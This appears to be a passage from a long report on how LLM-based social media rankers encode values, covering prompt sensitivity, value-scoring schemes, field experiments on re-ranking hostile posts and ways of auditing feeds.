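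The two findings are compatible because Röttger and colleagues changed the answer format, while Mazeika and colleagues looked for consistency among forced choices. A model's forced choices could fit one coherent scale even if it gives quite different answers when it can write freely.

Even if a model's tendencies vary between formats, a ranker with one fixed prompt applies the same prompt to every post, so a tendency that appears only under that prompt still affects every author it ranks. The value belongs to the model and the prompt together, and a platform that changes either would have to measure it again. Röttger's result also means that asking the model about its politics can't replace testing the ranker. Khan and colleagues found that some models' stated preferences among news outlets matched their choices between labelled stories, but for other models the match was poor.

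If Mazeika's result extends to posts, an auditor could estimate a capable model's preference scale from a sample of its choices and use it to predict others. The preferences might also be harder to remove, because they could stay much the same after a platform reworded its prompt.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether prompts can change what a model favours. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, but this did little and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist sources. But when they told GPT-4.1 Nano to look for a low price on Amazon, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. Giving a model something specific to look for seems to work better than telling it to ignore something it already responds to.

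Some tendencies even reverse when the prompt changes. In the April experiment, all three models picked posts that were more toxic than average when the prompt asked for engaging ones, and less toxic than average when it asked for informative ones. In November, GPT-4o Mini favoured women's posts by about 7 points under the "popular" and "engaging" prompts, and men's by about 7 points under "controversial". It would be misleading to say that this model favours women or men without giving the prompt. The left's advantage changed more in size than in direction, so it is more likely to reflect a value of the models themselves.

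### From the laboratory to a real feed

In most of these experiments, the model's choice was the final result. In a feed, the model's label may be one term among many, and its effect depends on its weight, as with Instagram's informativeness score. Suppose an LLM rates a famous newspaper's report 0.2 higher for informativeness than an equally good report from a local website, because of the newspaper's name. If the weight is small and the local report has higher predicted engagement, the label is still biased, but the bias may not change which report ranks higher.

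If a platform instead used a filter that removed every post with an informativeness score below 0.5, the same 0.2 difference would have no effect on reports that scored 0.9 and 0.7, but the filter would remove the local report if the scores were 0.6 and 0.4.

Order effects may carry over least to X's feed. They arise when a model sees several posts together, but X's code stores labels for each post separately. If Grok also grades each post separately, the order of posts can't affect the grades. A system that asks a model to sort a whole feed would be fully exposed to order effects.

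Small differences between grades are also unreliable. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini usually came within one grade of human ratings of newsworthiness, but a reporter found them less useful for finer judgments, such as whether a story was new. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), which had models rate 30 news articles on editorial criteria, warns that the same prompt may not always produce the same answer. If two posts are only one grade apart, their order in a feed may be mostly noise.

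The choice of models also limits what these experiments show. Those in Pagan's two studies date from 2024 and 2025, and Laurito's are older still. Germani and Spitale tested Grok 2, but on whether it agreed with statements, not on the labels that X uses. The experimental rankings also had no personalisation or feedback from readers. In a real feed, a user who never clicks on news would probably see less of it, whatever the model favours, while a user who follows politics closely might see more of it because of both the model and the personalisation.

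The experiments most closely resemble services in which a model builds the feed more directly. Pagan and colleagues note that Bluesky has launched one called Attie, which runs on Claude and assembles a feed from a user's description. They tested a Claude model but not Attie, and a user's description would usually contain more detail than "Rank these posts". The less the user specifies, the more the result is likely to depend on the model's own preferences.

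## Can a ranker's values be written down, and does the feed then follow them?

Someone who asks a feed builder for "serious news" leaves the model to decide what counts as serious. A ranking specification can leave less to the model, because it states what the ranker should favour in enough detail for an LLM to apply it to each post. Research teams that write such specifications follow roughly the same steps:

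1. Choose a value, such as informativeness.
2. Define it in words.
3. Have an LLM score every post against the definition.
4. Compare a sample of the scores with people's ratings.
5. Multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results if there are several values.
6. Sort the feed by the total.

The definition alone can change the order completely. Suppose two editors of a town's feed both want it to favour "informative" posts. One defines that as "contains many specific facts that a reader could check", and the other as "tells residents something new that they can act on today". An LLM that applied each definition sensibly might score three invented posts like this, from 0 to 10:

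| Post | Checkable facts | New and usable today | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation of how the town's bridge carries its load, with figures | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| An angry complaint that quotes the new parking charges | 5 | 7 | 6.0 |
| A warning that Mill Lane is flooded by the school | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

The first definition puts the bridge at the top and the flood last, and the second reverses that order. If the editors compromise by averaging the scores, the complaint comes first, although neither definition puts it there. A platform that says only that it ranks for informativeness could mean any of these three feeds.

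### Nineteen values in one formula

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* takes its definitions of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges 19 basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and tolerance, reflect similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 19 definitions, two posts they had scored by hand and the post to score. The model then rated how strongly the post supported each value, from 0 (no support) to 6 (strong support).

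Users can then give each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the program ranks posts by a weighted sum like X's, with value scores in place of predicted probabilities. Because the formula adds the weighted scores, conflicting values can cancel out. If a user wants more caring (1) and less achievement (−1), a post about a nurse winning an award might score 5 on both and total 0, the same as a post that expresses neither. Each weight also applies to every post, so users can't, for example, ask for more caring only in political posts.

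The researchers checked the labels on about 4,500 posts that at least four people had rated. GPT-4o's scores differed from the mean human rating by 0.95 points on average, while one person's rating differed from the mean of the others by 1.07. By this measure, the model did worse than a single person on only three values: stimulation, achievement and personal security.

A small average error like that doesn't show that a model can find the posts that express a value, because most posts express few of the values. The ratings came from *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), where the average rating for dominance across the full set of posts was about 0.4. A program that gave every post a 0 for dominance would be off by only about 0.4 points on average, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o.

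### Can users recognise the feed they asked for?

A computer does the sorting, so the feed always follows the formula. It is harder to establish whether the feed matches what the user meant. In the value-alignment study, 141 X users filled in a 57-question survey about their values. The researchers then took roughly 270 posts at a time from each user's "For You" feed and made two feeds of 20 posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value the user held strongly. They asked the user which feed contained more of that value.

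Users picked the right feed 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Assuming they either recognised the feed or guessed at random, they recognised it in about 52% of trials. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring, 62.0% for freedom of action and 47.1% for avoiding upsetting others, though the last figure comes from only 17 trials.

In a second experiment, 250 users set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider picked the right feed 72.6% of the time. Those who changed more than one picked it 61.5% of the time, which by the same reasoning means they recognised it in only 23% of trials. This may have been difficult partly because X's order already reflects some of what users want. In a smaller follow-up that used a random order as the comparison, users who could move all 19 sliders chose correctly 69.4% of the time.

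On average, the re-ranked feeds also expressed more of every kind of value than X's feed did, a side effect that no slider controlled. This happened because re-ranking promoted posts with values in them. A weather report that scores 0 on every value would drop below such posts, even if the user had nothing against weather reports.

### A scale for anti-democratic attitudes

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, started from an eight-part scale that political scientists use in surveys. Its parts include dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and distrust of people in general. They use the term "societal objective function" for a ranking goal built from an established social-science concept like this one, instead of the predicted engagement that most feeds would use.

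The survey scale measures what people think, so Jia and colleagues had to adapt it to posts. They scored how far each post would promote each of the eight attitudes in its audience, from 1 to 3, and added the scores to get a total between 8 and 24. Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts this way and agreed closely (0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers then turned their rating instructions into prompts for GPT-4, refined the wording on 205 of the posts and tested it on the other 200. GPT-4's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the researchers' totals. In the team's experiments, feeds that moved high-scoring posts down reduced readers' hostility towards the other party, but that doesn't show that each part of the score measures what its name suggests.

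GPT-4 did badly on the part called "support for undemocratic practices". It matched the researchers' ratings on 72.5% of the test posts, while a program that always answered 1 would have matched about 99%, because the researchers gave about 99% of the posts a 1. Under the instructions, a post gets a 2 for partisan name-calling or emotion even if it doesn't support anything undemocratic. GPT-4 may have followed that rule more literally than the researchers did, since emotion appears in more than 1% of political posts.

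The same instructions give a post a 3 only if it supports undemocratic practices and contains both name-calling and emotion. A calm, polite argument for ignoring an election result fits none of the three grades. The rule is therefore partly about tone, which readers couldn't tell from the score's name alone.

### A library of 78 values

Jia and colleagues chose one goal for everyone. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that lets users choose from 78 values. They started with 145 values from six published lists, some from psychology and some from research on online platforms. They removed those that a model could not judge from a single post, which left 111, and then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts.

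The extension collects about 70 posts from the user's X feed, has GPT-4o-mini score them from 0 to 2 on each chosen value, and sorts them by the weighted sum. Kolluri and colleagues compared the model's judgments with people's on 12 values, using 30 posts for each. The model and people agreed 81.2% of the time on whether a value was present, but most values in the extension's library have no accuracy figure of their own.

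Alexandria offers "Knowledge, Informativeness" and "Usefulness" as separate values, so the two editors in the earlier example could each have their own slider. In one experiment, 88.6% of the 44 users who had the full library set a weight for "Knowledge, Informativeness", more than for any other value, but the extension had suggested it when they started.

The values on offer also affect what users seem to want. People who had only one of the original lists gave "Equality" an average weight of 0.50 if their list included it, while people with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues think the second group may have preferred more specific values, such as tolerance or compassion. A platform that offers a short list could therefore conclude that its users care a lot about equality, when they might have picked something else from a longer one.

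*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* criticises Alexandria for not recording which values conflict. But the paper's own formula doesn't use Schwartz's circle either, so a user can still turn two opposing values up at once. The researchers used the circle to help choose values that cover the main tensions.

### Why good post scores don't produce a balanced feed

Kolluri and colleagues left out "Diversity of Content" because no single post can express it. More accurate scoring would not solve this problem. Suppose a feed has room for two posts about parking charges and should show one from each side. Two posts are in favour and two are against, each with a fixed score. If the lowest-scoring post is in favour, and the pool contains only that post and the two against, the two against will outrank it and fill the feed. The same happens in reverse if the lowest-scoring post is against.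 Ties aside, no set of fixed scores can give a balanced feed from every pool.

A ranker can avoid this if its last step considers the posts it has already chosen, as Instagram's Explore page does when it penalises successive posts by one author. Someone still has to decide what balance means. Natali Helberger, a media law scholar, has described four roles for news recommenders, each based on a theory of democracy. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) turned these roles into measurable targets. The table applies them to an invented case in which 80% of the available articles support the parking charges and 20% oppose them.

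| Role | What the recommender should do | Target mix | Preferred tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Serve each reader's own interests | None set | None set |
| Participatory | Give citizens shared topics at a level they can follow | 80:20 | Somewhat emotional |
| Deliberative | Present opposing views for debate | 50:50 | Calm |
| Critical | Give space to voices that people rarely hear | 20:80 | Emotional |

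Three of these roles each set a different target for the mix of opinions. The targets apply to all recommendations taken together, so not every reader needs to see the full range. Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of role to the media organisation. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in *RADio*, add that most current recommenders fit the liberal role inadvertently.

An earlier version of that work, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, provides a way to measure how far a ranked list is from its target. Each item counts for 1 divided by its position, so the second counts half as much as the first. If P is the target mix, Q is the weighted mix in the feed and M is the average of the two, the distance is

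D = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

D is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the target is 50:50 and a feed shows two posts in favour, followed by two against. The top two places carry 72% of the weight, so the weighted mix is 72:28 and D is 0.19. If the same four posts are reordered as one in favour, two against and one in favour, the weighted mix is 60:40 and D falls to 0.09.

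Position matters to readers, but perhaps less than this weighting assumes. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people the same Reddit posts in different orders. Moving a post from the top to places six to ten made the odds of people choosing to read it about 40% lower, while RADio's weighting gives sixth place 83% less weight than first. But the participants had up to two minutes to look over ten posts, and someone scrolling a real feed may never reach the sixth.

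RADio also measures how closely recommendations match a reader's past interests, how much different readers' feeds overlap, how emotional the articles are and how often minority voices appear. A recommender can do well on one measure and badly on another. *D-RDW* (2025) reports that its recommender was among the closest to its comparison mix for news categories but among the furthest for political parties. Vrijenhoek and colleagues intend the measures as tools for developers and don't set passing thresholds.

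All of these measures still depend on labels for individual items. The 2020 version counts mentions of people from minority groups, for example, so an article that insults a minority politician could improve a feed's score for minority voices.

### Does the label measure the value?

Two careful teams can define the same label in opposite ways. The annotation instructions in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) counted a sentence that violates a value as expressing it, while the value-alignment researchers gave such posts a 0. A post calling for an end to a town's harvest parade could score highly for tradition under the first rule but would score 0 under the second. If a user asked for less tradition, a ranker using the first rule would push the post down, and one using the second would not.

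*Revisiting Noise* proposes recording separately how strongly a sentence expresses a value and whether the sentence supports that value. A ranker could then treat praise of the parade, attacks on it, and unrelated posts each differently.

Deciding what counts as support still takes interpretation. One of the two hand-scored examples in the value-alignment prompt is a post by someone filming in a war zone, who says people carrying white flags have been shot. The researchers gave it a 6 for caring. The post does appeal to concern for the victims, but a user who turns up "caring" hoping for a gentler feed might get more reports like it.

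The recognition test is the best reply to this worry because it compares the label with what users understand by the word. "Caring" did very well on the test, so its label seems to capture much of what people mean, even if some posts would surprise them. "Avoiding upsetting others" did poorly, which suggests that its label, its definition or the available posts did not match users' understanding.

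### Whose ratings count as correct?

Checking an LLM against people assumes that people agree. Epstein and colleagues (2025) trained 1,079 Americans on what the values mean, then had them rate 5,211 posts from X. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for others in it and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed a lot about whether it expressed humility.

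For each post, Epstein and colleagues compared how two sources ordered the 19 values, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 no relationship.

| One person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after training on 600 posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| A version adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

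The figures are low partly because they are correlations. If one person gives a post a single point for humility, another gives it a single point for caring, and both give zeros for everything else, the correlation is about −0.05, although the two ratings are nearly the same. The comparisons between rows are more informative. Unmodified GPT-4o agreed with people less than they agreed with one another by this measure, but it looked better than a single person when the value-alignment researchers measured average error. The prompts differed, but the choice of measure probably explains much of the contrast.

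Some of the disagreement tracked raters' own values and politics. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value predicted how they rated its presence in posts. Republicans were also more likely than others to see values such as humility and concern for nature. A platform that hired different raters would therefore get different "correct" answers, and a model trained on those answers would learn to rate posts differently.

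A model's measured agreement with people also depends on how agreement is defined. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people independently chose the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, and picked the same one 62.4% of the time. The label that two language models had jointly chosen matched at least one person's choice in 95.0% of cases, but matched both in only 61.1%. A company could report either figure as its model's agreement with people.

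Epstein and colleagues respond to the disagreement by personalising the labels. Each user rates 25 posts for particular values, and a second model uses these ratings to adjust GPT-4o's scores. This gave the best agreement in the table, and the gains were larger for men and Republicans, which suggests that the shared labels suited them less. But personal labels make a ranker harder to audit, because two users with identical weights could get different feeds from the same pool. An auditor would have to know how the system predicts each user will read a post.

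### What happens if someone rewords the prompt?

The two definitions of "informative" reversed the order of three posts, but the definitions had different meanings. A fairer test of the method would use paraphrases of a single definition, such as "contains many checkable facts" and "is rich in facts that a reader can verify". If those produced very different feeds, the written value would hardly determine the order.

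The accuracy figures for these systems don't show how much paraphrasing the prompt would change the order of posts, because each figure applies to a particular prompt. Experiments by Pagan and colleagues found large changes when the prompt asked for controversial posts instead of popular ones, but that changes the criterion as well as the wording. The effect of paraphrasing alone is still an open question for these scorers.

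A platform could easily test how much the prompt's wording affects the ranking by scoring the same posts with ten paraphrases and counting how many of the top 20 stay there. It would also need to run one prompt several times, because both the value-alignment researchers and Jia and colleagues used settings that allow a model to answer the same prompt differently. Only changes beyond that variation would come from the wording.

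Coarse scales could make the problem worse. If 50 of Alexandria's 70 posts tie on a score of 1, a paraphrase that raises one of them to 2 can move it past the other 49. Adding up several scores reduces the effect of a mistake in any one, which may be why the poor result for undemocratic practices did little damage to the total in Jia and colleagues' test. They also got comparable results from the older GPT-3.5, so their method doesn't seem to depend on one model. A platform could make its order more stable by averaging the scores from several paraphrases, though this would take more computation.

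### Writing for the scorer

Once authors know what a ranker rewards, some will tailor their posts to it. Gurjar and colleagues, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that social media users who suddenly became popular posted more often and made their later posts more like the ones that had brought them attention. Higher-ranked posts get more readers, so publishing a scoring rule would give authors a similar reason to write more of whatever scores well.

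Authors could exploit the weighted sum by mentioning several values in one post. Suppose many users give caring, tolerance and equality a weight of 1 each. A moving account of looking after a sick parent might score 6 for caring and 0 for the other two, for a total of 6. A slogan that mentions all three values might score 3 on each, for a total of 9. With Jia and colleagues' prompt, an author could lower a post's score by removing the insults and keeping the argument against accepting the election result.

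The accuracy checks used posts whose authors had no reason to seek a high score, so they are weak evidence of how well a scorer would handle posts written to get one. A platform would have to keep comparing the model's scores with people's ratings of new posts, especially those that score unusually high. It could also limit how much a post can gain from expressing several values at once.

Keeping the prompt secret makes it harder to exploit, which is the reason X gave for withholding its own. But secrecy also prevents users from checking what the platform means by a value, and authors can still learn a lot by watching which posts do well. If users set their own weights, as they do in Alexandria, authors have no single set of weights to optimize for, although they could still target the most popular values.

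Adapting a post to a scorer can help or harm readers. If a ranker rewards checkable facts, the author of the parking complaint might add the date the charges begin, which is useful, or ten irrelevant figures, which may raise the score just as much but make the post worse. Epstein and colleagues also warn that advertisers could use value labels to tailor their persuasion to what each person cares about. They suggest requiring advertisers to disclose this tailoring and letting users opt out.

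## Does changing a ranker's values change what people think and feel?

A feed can follow its specification and still have little effect on the people who read it. In the Reddit experiment by Chan and colleagues, a post's position affected whether people chose to read it, but made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought it was. So if re-ranking changes opinions, it probably does so by changing which posts people read. To test this, researchers need to alter the mix of posts in a live feed that people read for days or months.

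### Re-ranking a platform from outside

Researchers can alter X's feed without X's help because the ranked posts reach the user's browser before they appear on the screen. A browser extension, which participants agree to install, intercepts the posts there and sends their text to the researchers' server. A model scores the posts, the server reorders them, and the browser shows the result as if it had come from X. The researchers randomly assign participants to see either the new order or X's own.

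Sending posts through the server takes time, and a slow feed could put people in a bad mood. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) therefore sent the control group's posts through the same server and returned everyone's posts after the same half-second delay. An extension like theirs can rearrange only the few dozen posts it has fetched, and it can't change the feed in a phone app, where most people use social media.

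Bluesky's custom feeds let researchers write the whole ranker and choose which posts it ranks. But an engagement-based feed made this way is only the researchers' imitation of the feeds on large platforms.

### Turning partisan hostility down and up

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Affective polarisation means dislike of the other party's supporters, rather than disagreement with their policies. A language model checked political posts for the eight attitudes that Jia and colleagues had used, such as support for partisan violence. The team classified a post as "hostile" (this report's term) if it expressed at least four of them.

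*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes two separate experiments, each with its own control group. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in the experiment that pushed hostile posts down and 529 were in the one that added more of them. After three days with X's normal feed, the re-ranking ran for seven days.

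The team deleted no posts, and anyone who scrolled far enough would still reach the demoted ones. Northeastern University quotes co-author Chenyan Jia as saying that removing posts might have raised concerns about censorship.

The table shows the differences from the control groups. All the survey scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Hostile posts pushed down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
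| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The effects on warmth after the experiment are statistically significant but imprecise. The 95% interval for pushing hostile posts down runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. About 74% of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they are less likely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

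The effects on anger and sadness seem to have been brief, since a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. The placement of the in-feed questions may explain part of this, because the answers partly reflect what people had just read. In the experiment that pushed hostile posts down, the control group saw the questions just after a hostile post, while the treated group saw them in the same place without that post.

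Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement (visits, time spent, likes or reposts) in either experiment. But people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and the repost rate rose when hostile posts were added. A larger trial might find that reducing hostile posts has a commercial cost.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from seeing less hostility and how much from seeing less politics in general. Before the re-ranking, 32% of the posts participants saw were political, and about a third of those were hostile. If all the hostile posts were replaced with the same mix of posts as the rest of the feed, politics would fall to about 24% of the feed. Some people may feel warmer towards the other party because they read less about politics. A comparison group whose feed demoted an equal number of calm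 political posts would help separate the two explanations.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer trial from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. They held a competition for ranking ideas, took three of the entries, and added two rankers of their own. Participants got either the platforms' normal order or one of these five:

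- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that a Google classifier scored highly for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that GPT-4o rated as ideologically surprising, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
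- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that GPT-4o-mini predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services consider reliable.

An index of affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankers. The evidence for this fall is modest. It passed the usual 5% significance threshold, but Stray and colleagues had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the ten would still pass about 40% of the time. But the estimate for each of the five rankers was a decrease, which also fits Piccardi's result.

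Only the rankers *Add News* (0.044) and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* (0.042) had significant effects individually. *Add News* relied on human ratings of outlets and matched stories to each user's interests, so no model had to judge whether a post was constructive. *Diverse Approval* depended entirely on such judgments, and its designers had not systematically validated the model's predictions of what each party would value. Its weak result could mean that the idea doesn't work or that GPT-4o-mini is bad at predicting what Republicans and Democrats like.

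The commercial results differed by platform. People spent about 19 more seconds a day on X, but 22 fewer on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit. User experience got slightly worse on an index covering things like meaningful connections and upsetting content. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, one of which had the largest estimated effect on polarisation, caused most of that decline. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. News knowledge didn't improve either, even though *Add News* was meant to increase it.

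### What people on Bluesky thought others believed

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) mainly studied people's beliefs about other users. They recruited 2,000 Bluesky users and assigned each person one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed showed the newest posts first. Another favoured popular posts similar to those the user had engaged with before. The third, the "diversified extremity" feed, also started from likely engagement, but it lowered the scores of political posts that were toxic or came from "superposters" (accounts with more than five posts in 24 hours) and raised the scores of constructive political posts.

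Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) quotes William Brady, who led the research, as saying that with this third feed the team wasn't "making any kind of top-down decision about content itself" and was only reducing the influence of extreme users. But the formula in the paper's supplement includes terms for toxicity and constructiveness, both of which concern content, so the feed's effects can't be credited only to superposters' reduced influence.

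The feed also contained slightly less constructive content than the engagement-based feed, even though its formula rewarded such content. Superposters wrote more of the posts that the classifier labelled constructive, so penalising superposters removed some of what the ranker was supposed to promote. About 10% of constructive posts also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement-based feed amplified.

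After the election, people with the engagement-based feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the time-ordered one. They also came to think their own political side disliked the other side more, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). Their own positions on issues such as abortion and gun control hardly moved. Most of the estimated differences in how extreme those positions were fell within one point on a 100-point scale, and none was significant.

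People with the engagement-based feed rated toxic political posts 4 to 5 points less acceptable, on a scale from −50 to 50, than people with the time-ordered feed did. The difference appeared both in their own views and in the views they attributed to other users. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people who saw more toxic posts to think that others found such posts acceptable. Brady suggests that toxic posts often attract objections, and that readers take the fighting as a sign of disapproval.

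The diversified feed moved these ratings back up by 3 to 4 points, although one of the four comparisons narrowly missed statistical significance. Northwestern University describes this as an improvement in accuracy, because people with the engagement-based feed had underestimated how acceptable others found toxic posts. But it also means the feed designed to reduce toxicity made people somewhat more tolerant of it. Whether that is a benefit depends on whether accurate beliefs or strict norms matter more to the person judging.

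People also misjudged how much of Bluesky was political. Before the election, people with the engagement-based feed had more politics in their feeds than people with the time-ordered feed, but their estimates of the political share of Bluesky's posts were about 3 points lower. People with all three feeds overestimated that share by more than 30 points. An auditor who asked users what a platform was showing them could easily get the direction of a ranker's effect wrong.

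After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed did. Logins were about the same for every feed, but the instructions required participants to log in twice a day and engage at least three times a week, so the login figures are weak evidence that a platform could adopt the diversified feed without losing users.

### Why earlier trials found so little

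During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta tested several changes to Facebook and Instagram. They switched some users to a chronological feed, reduced reshared posts for others, and in another experiment showed people less from sources that shared their politics. According to a summary by Stray and colleagues, none of these changes detectably affected polarisation or other political attitudes.

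The 2024 trials may have found effects partly because they changed people's exposure to hostile posts more than a switch to time order does. Time order replaces much of a feed, but it can let in some hostile posts while removing others. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts from view. They also recruited only people who identified with a party and whose feeds were at least 5% political, and about a tenth of the posts these people saw were hostile. Someone whose feed is mostly football sees few hostile posts, so the same ranker would probably affect them less.

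A trial can also understate a ranker's effect if participants scroll feeds the ranker doesn't control. Piccardi and colleagues told people to use X only in the browser, where the extension worked. Stray and colleagues accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media use on a computer. Suppose a ranker would warm someone's feelings by 4 points if it controlled everything they saw. If it controlled only 40% of what they saw and the effect were proportional, the measured effect would be 1.6 points.

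A longer trial doesn't necessarily produce a larger effect. Piccardi's seven days of re-ranking moved feelings by about two points, while the people in Stray's last survey had used their new rankers for three to four months and showed a change of similar size. Longer trials are still useful because they can detect effects that wear off, or habits that take time to form. Whether a trial finds an effect also depends on what it measures. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, some political opinions changed but feelings about the other party did not, so a survey of only those feelings would have missed the effect.

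Dropouts are a bigger problem in long trials. In Stray's trial, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 (about 22%) answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that more people dropped out with the new rankers than with the normal feeds, which makes the comparison between groups more trustworthy. However, the results still describe people who keep a research extension for months.

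Even when dropout rates are similar, different kinds of people can also leave each group. In the Bluesky trial, which 1,475 people completed, dropout rates didn't differ significantly between feeds. But people with more extreme attitudes were more likely than others to stay if they had the time-ordered or engagement-based feed, and no more likely to stay if they had the diversified one. By the end, the groups may therefore have differed in the attitudes of the people who remained, as well as in their feeds.

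### How much is two points?

On the thermometer in these surveys, 0 means very cold feelings towards a party's supporters and 100 means very warm ones. A person who moves from 20 to 22 still dislikes the other side. An average increase of two points could also mean that one person in ten warmed by 20 points and nobody else changed.

Stray and colleagues compare their result of 1.5 points with Piccardi's 2.1, but Piccardi measured the change in warmth towards the other party, while Stray measured the change in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties. If someone rates their own party at 80 and the other at 20, the gap is 60. A two-point rise in the other party's rating or a two-point fall in their own party's would each shrink it to 58. In Stray's trial, people warmed to the other party and also cooled towards their own.

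Both teams translate their results into years. The gap between the parties in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, so 1.5 points equals two and a half years of growth. The arithmetic is right, but the effect sounds large mainly because the trend is slow. The effect looks tiny in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.027 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person with a new ranker would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person without one 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankers did nothing.

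Other attempts to reduce polarisation, mostly one-off exercises, have shifted thermometer scores by 5.4 points on average, according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite. Its authors also questioned whether those gains last and whether the exercises could reach millions of people. A platform could apply a new ranker to everyone and leave it running. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would then grow, because politicians and other prolific authors would adapt to what the ranker rewards. That is plausible, but an extension can't test it, since authors have no reason to change their posts for a few thousand participants.

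### From a trial to an audit

These trials show that the order of a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents and what they believe about other users. They don't show that any particular platform's ranker has this effect. Piccardi and colleagues changed the feed after X had ranked it, so they measured how people respond to more or fewer hostile posts, not how many of those posts X's ranker had added. They think X probably amplifies hostile posts, because political posts get more engagement than others. But they also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, so ranking by engagement could favour political posts without favouring hostile ones over moderate ones.

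Brady and colleagues measured what an engagement-based ranker added, but they had built that ranker themselves. Their results are good evidence about a common design, but an auditor of Instagram would still have to measure Instagram itself, because its formula has different weights and its users post about different things.

An auditor who finds that a ranker raises exposure to hostile posts by 23% can't conclude that it cools feelings by 2.5 points, because Piccardi's participants were partisans reading about politics during a presidential campaign. The effects also weren't proportional to exposure, since cutting hostile posts by 91% changed feelings about as much as increasing them by 23% did.

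A ranker can also encode values that no survey of its readers would detect. For example, a ranker that favors familiar authors gives newcomers less exposure, but its readers may feel no different.

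## How can outsiders measure a ranker's values from what it shows?

Airline booking provides an early case of a ranking that harmed people other than its users. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States could book flights on SABRE, American Airlines' computer system, which also listed competitors' flights. American's staff noticed that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the staff then chose sorting criteria, such as American's connecting points, that favored the airline's own flights. Travel agents and rival airlines noticed the bias because the top flight was often an American Airlines flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives.

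People checking how flights were ranked could use price and flying time as an obvious standard. But someone who suspects that a feed favours angry posts or familiar authors has to choose a standard, and also has to collect many feeds, because each user sees a different one.

### Four ways to collect feeds

Sandvig and colleagues proposed five kinds of algorithm audit. One examines the source code, and the other four rely on what a platform shows.

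| Design | What researchers do | What it can establish | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Request pages or data directly, many times | What a public ranking contains and how it changes | Personalised feeds may differ |
| Sock puppets | Run invented accounts | How a feed responds to one trait or action | Unrealistic behaviour, new accounts |
| Hired users | Pay people to carry out set tasks and save the results | What real accounts see under set conditions | Who signs up, and their past choices |
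| Donated data | Ask people to share records of ordinary use | What people see in daily life | Who volunteers, and no control over what they do |

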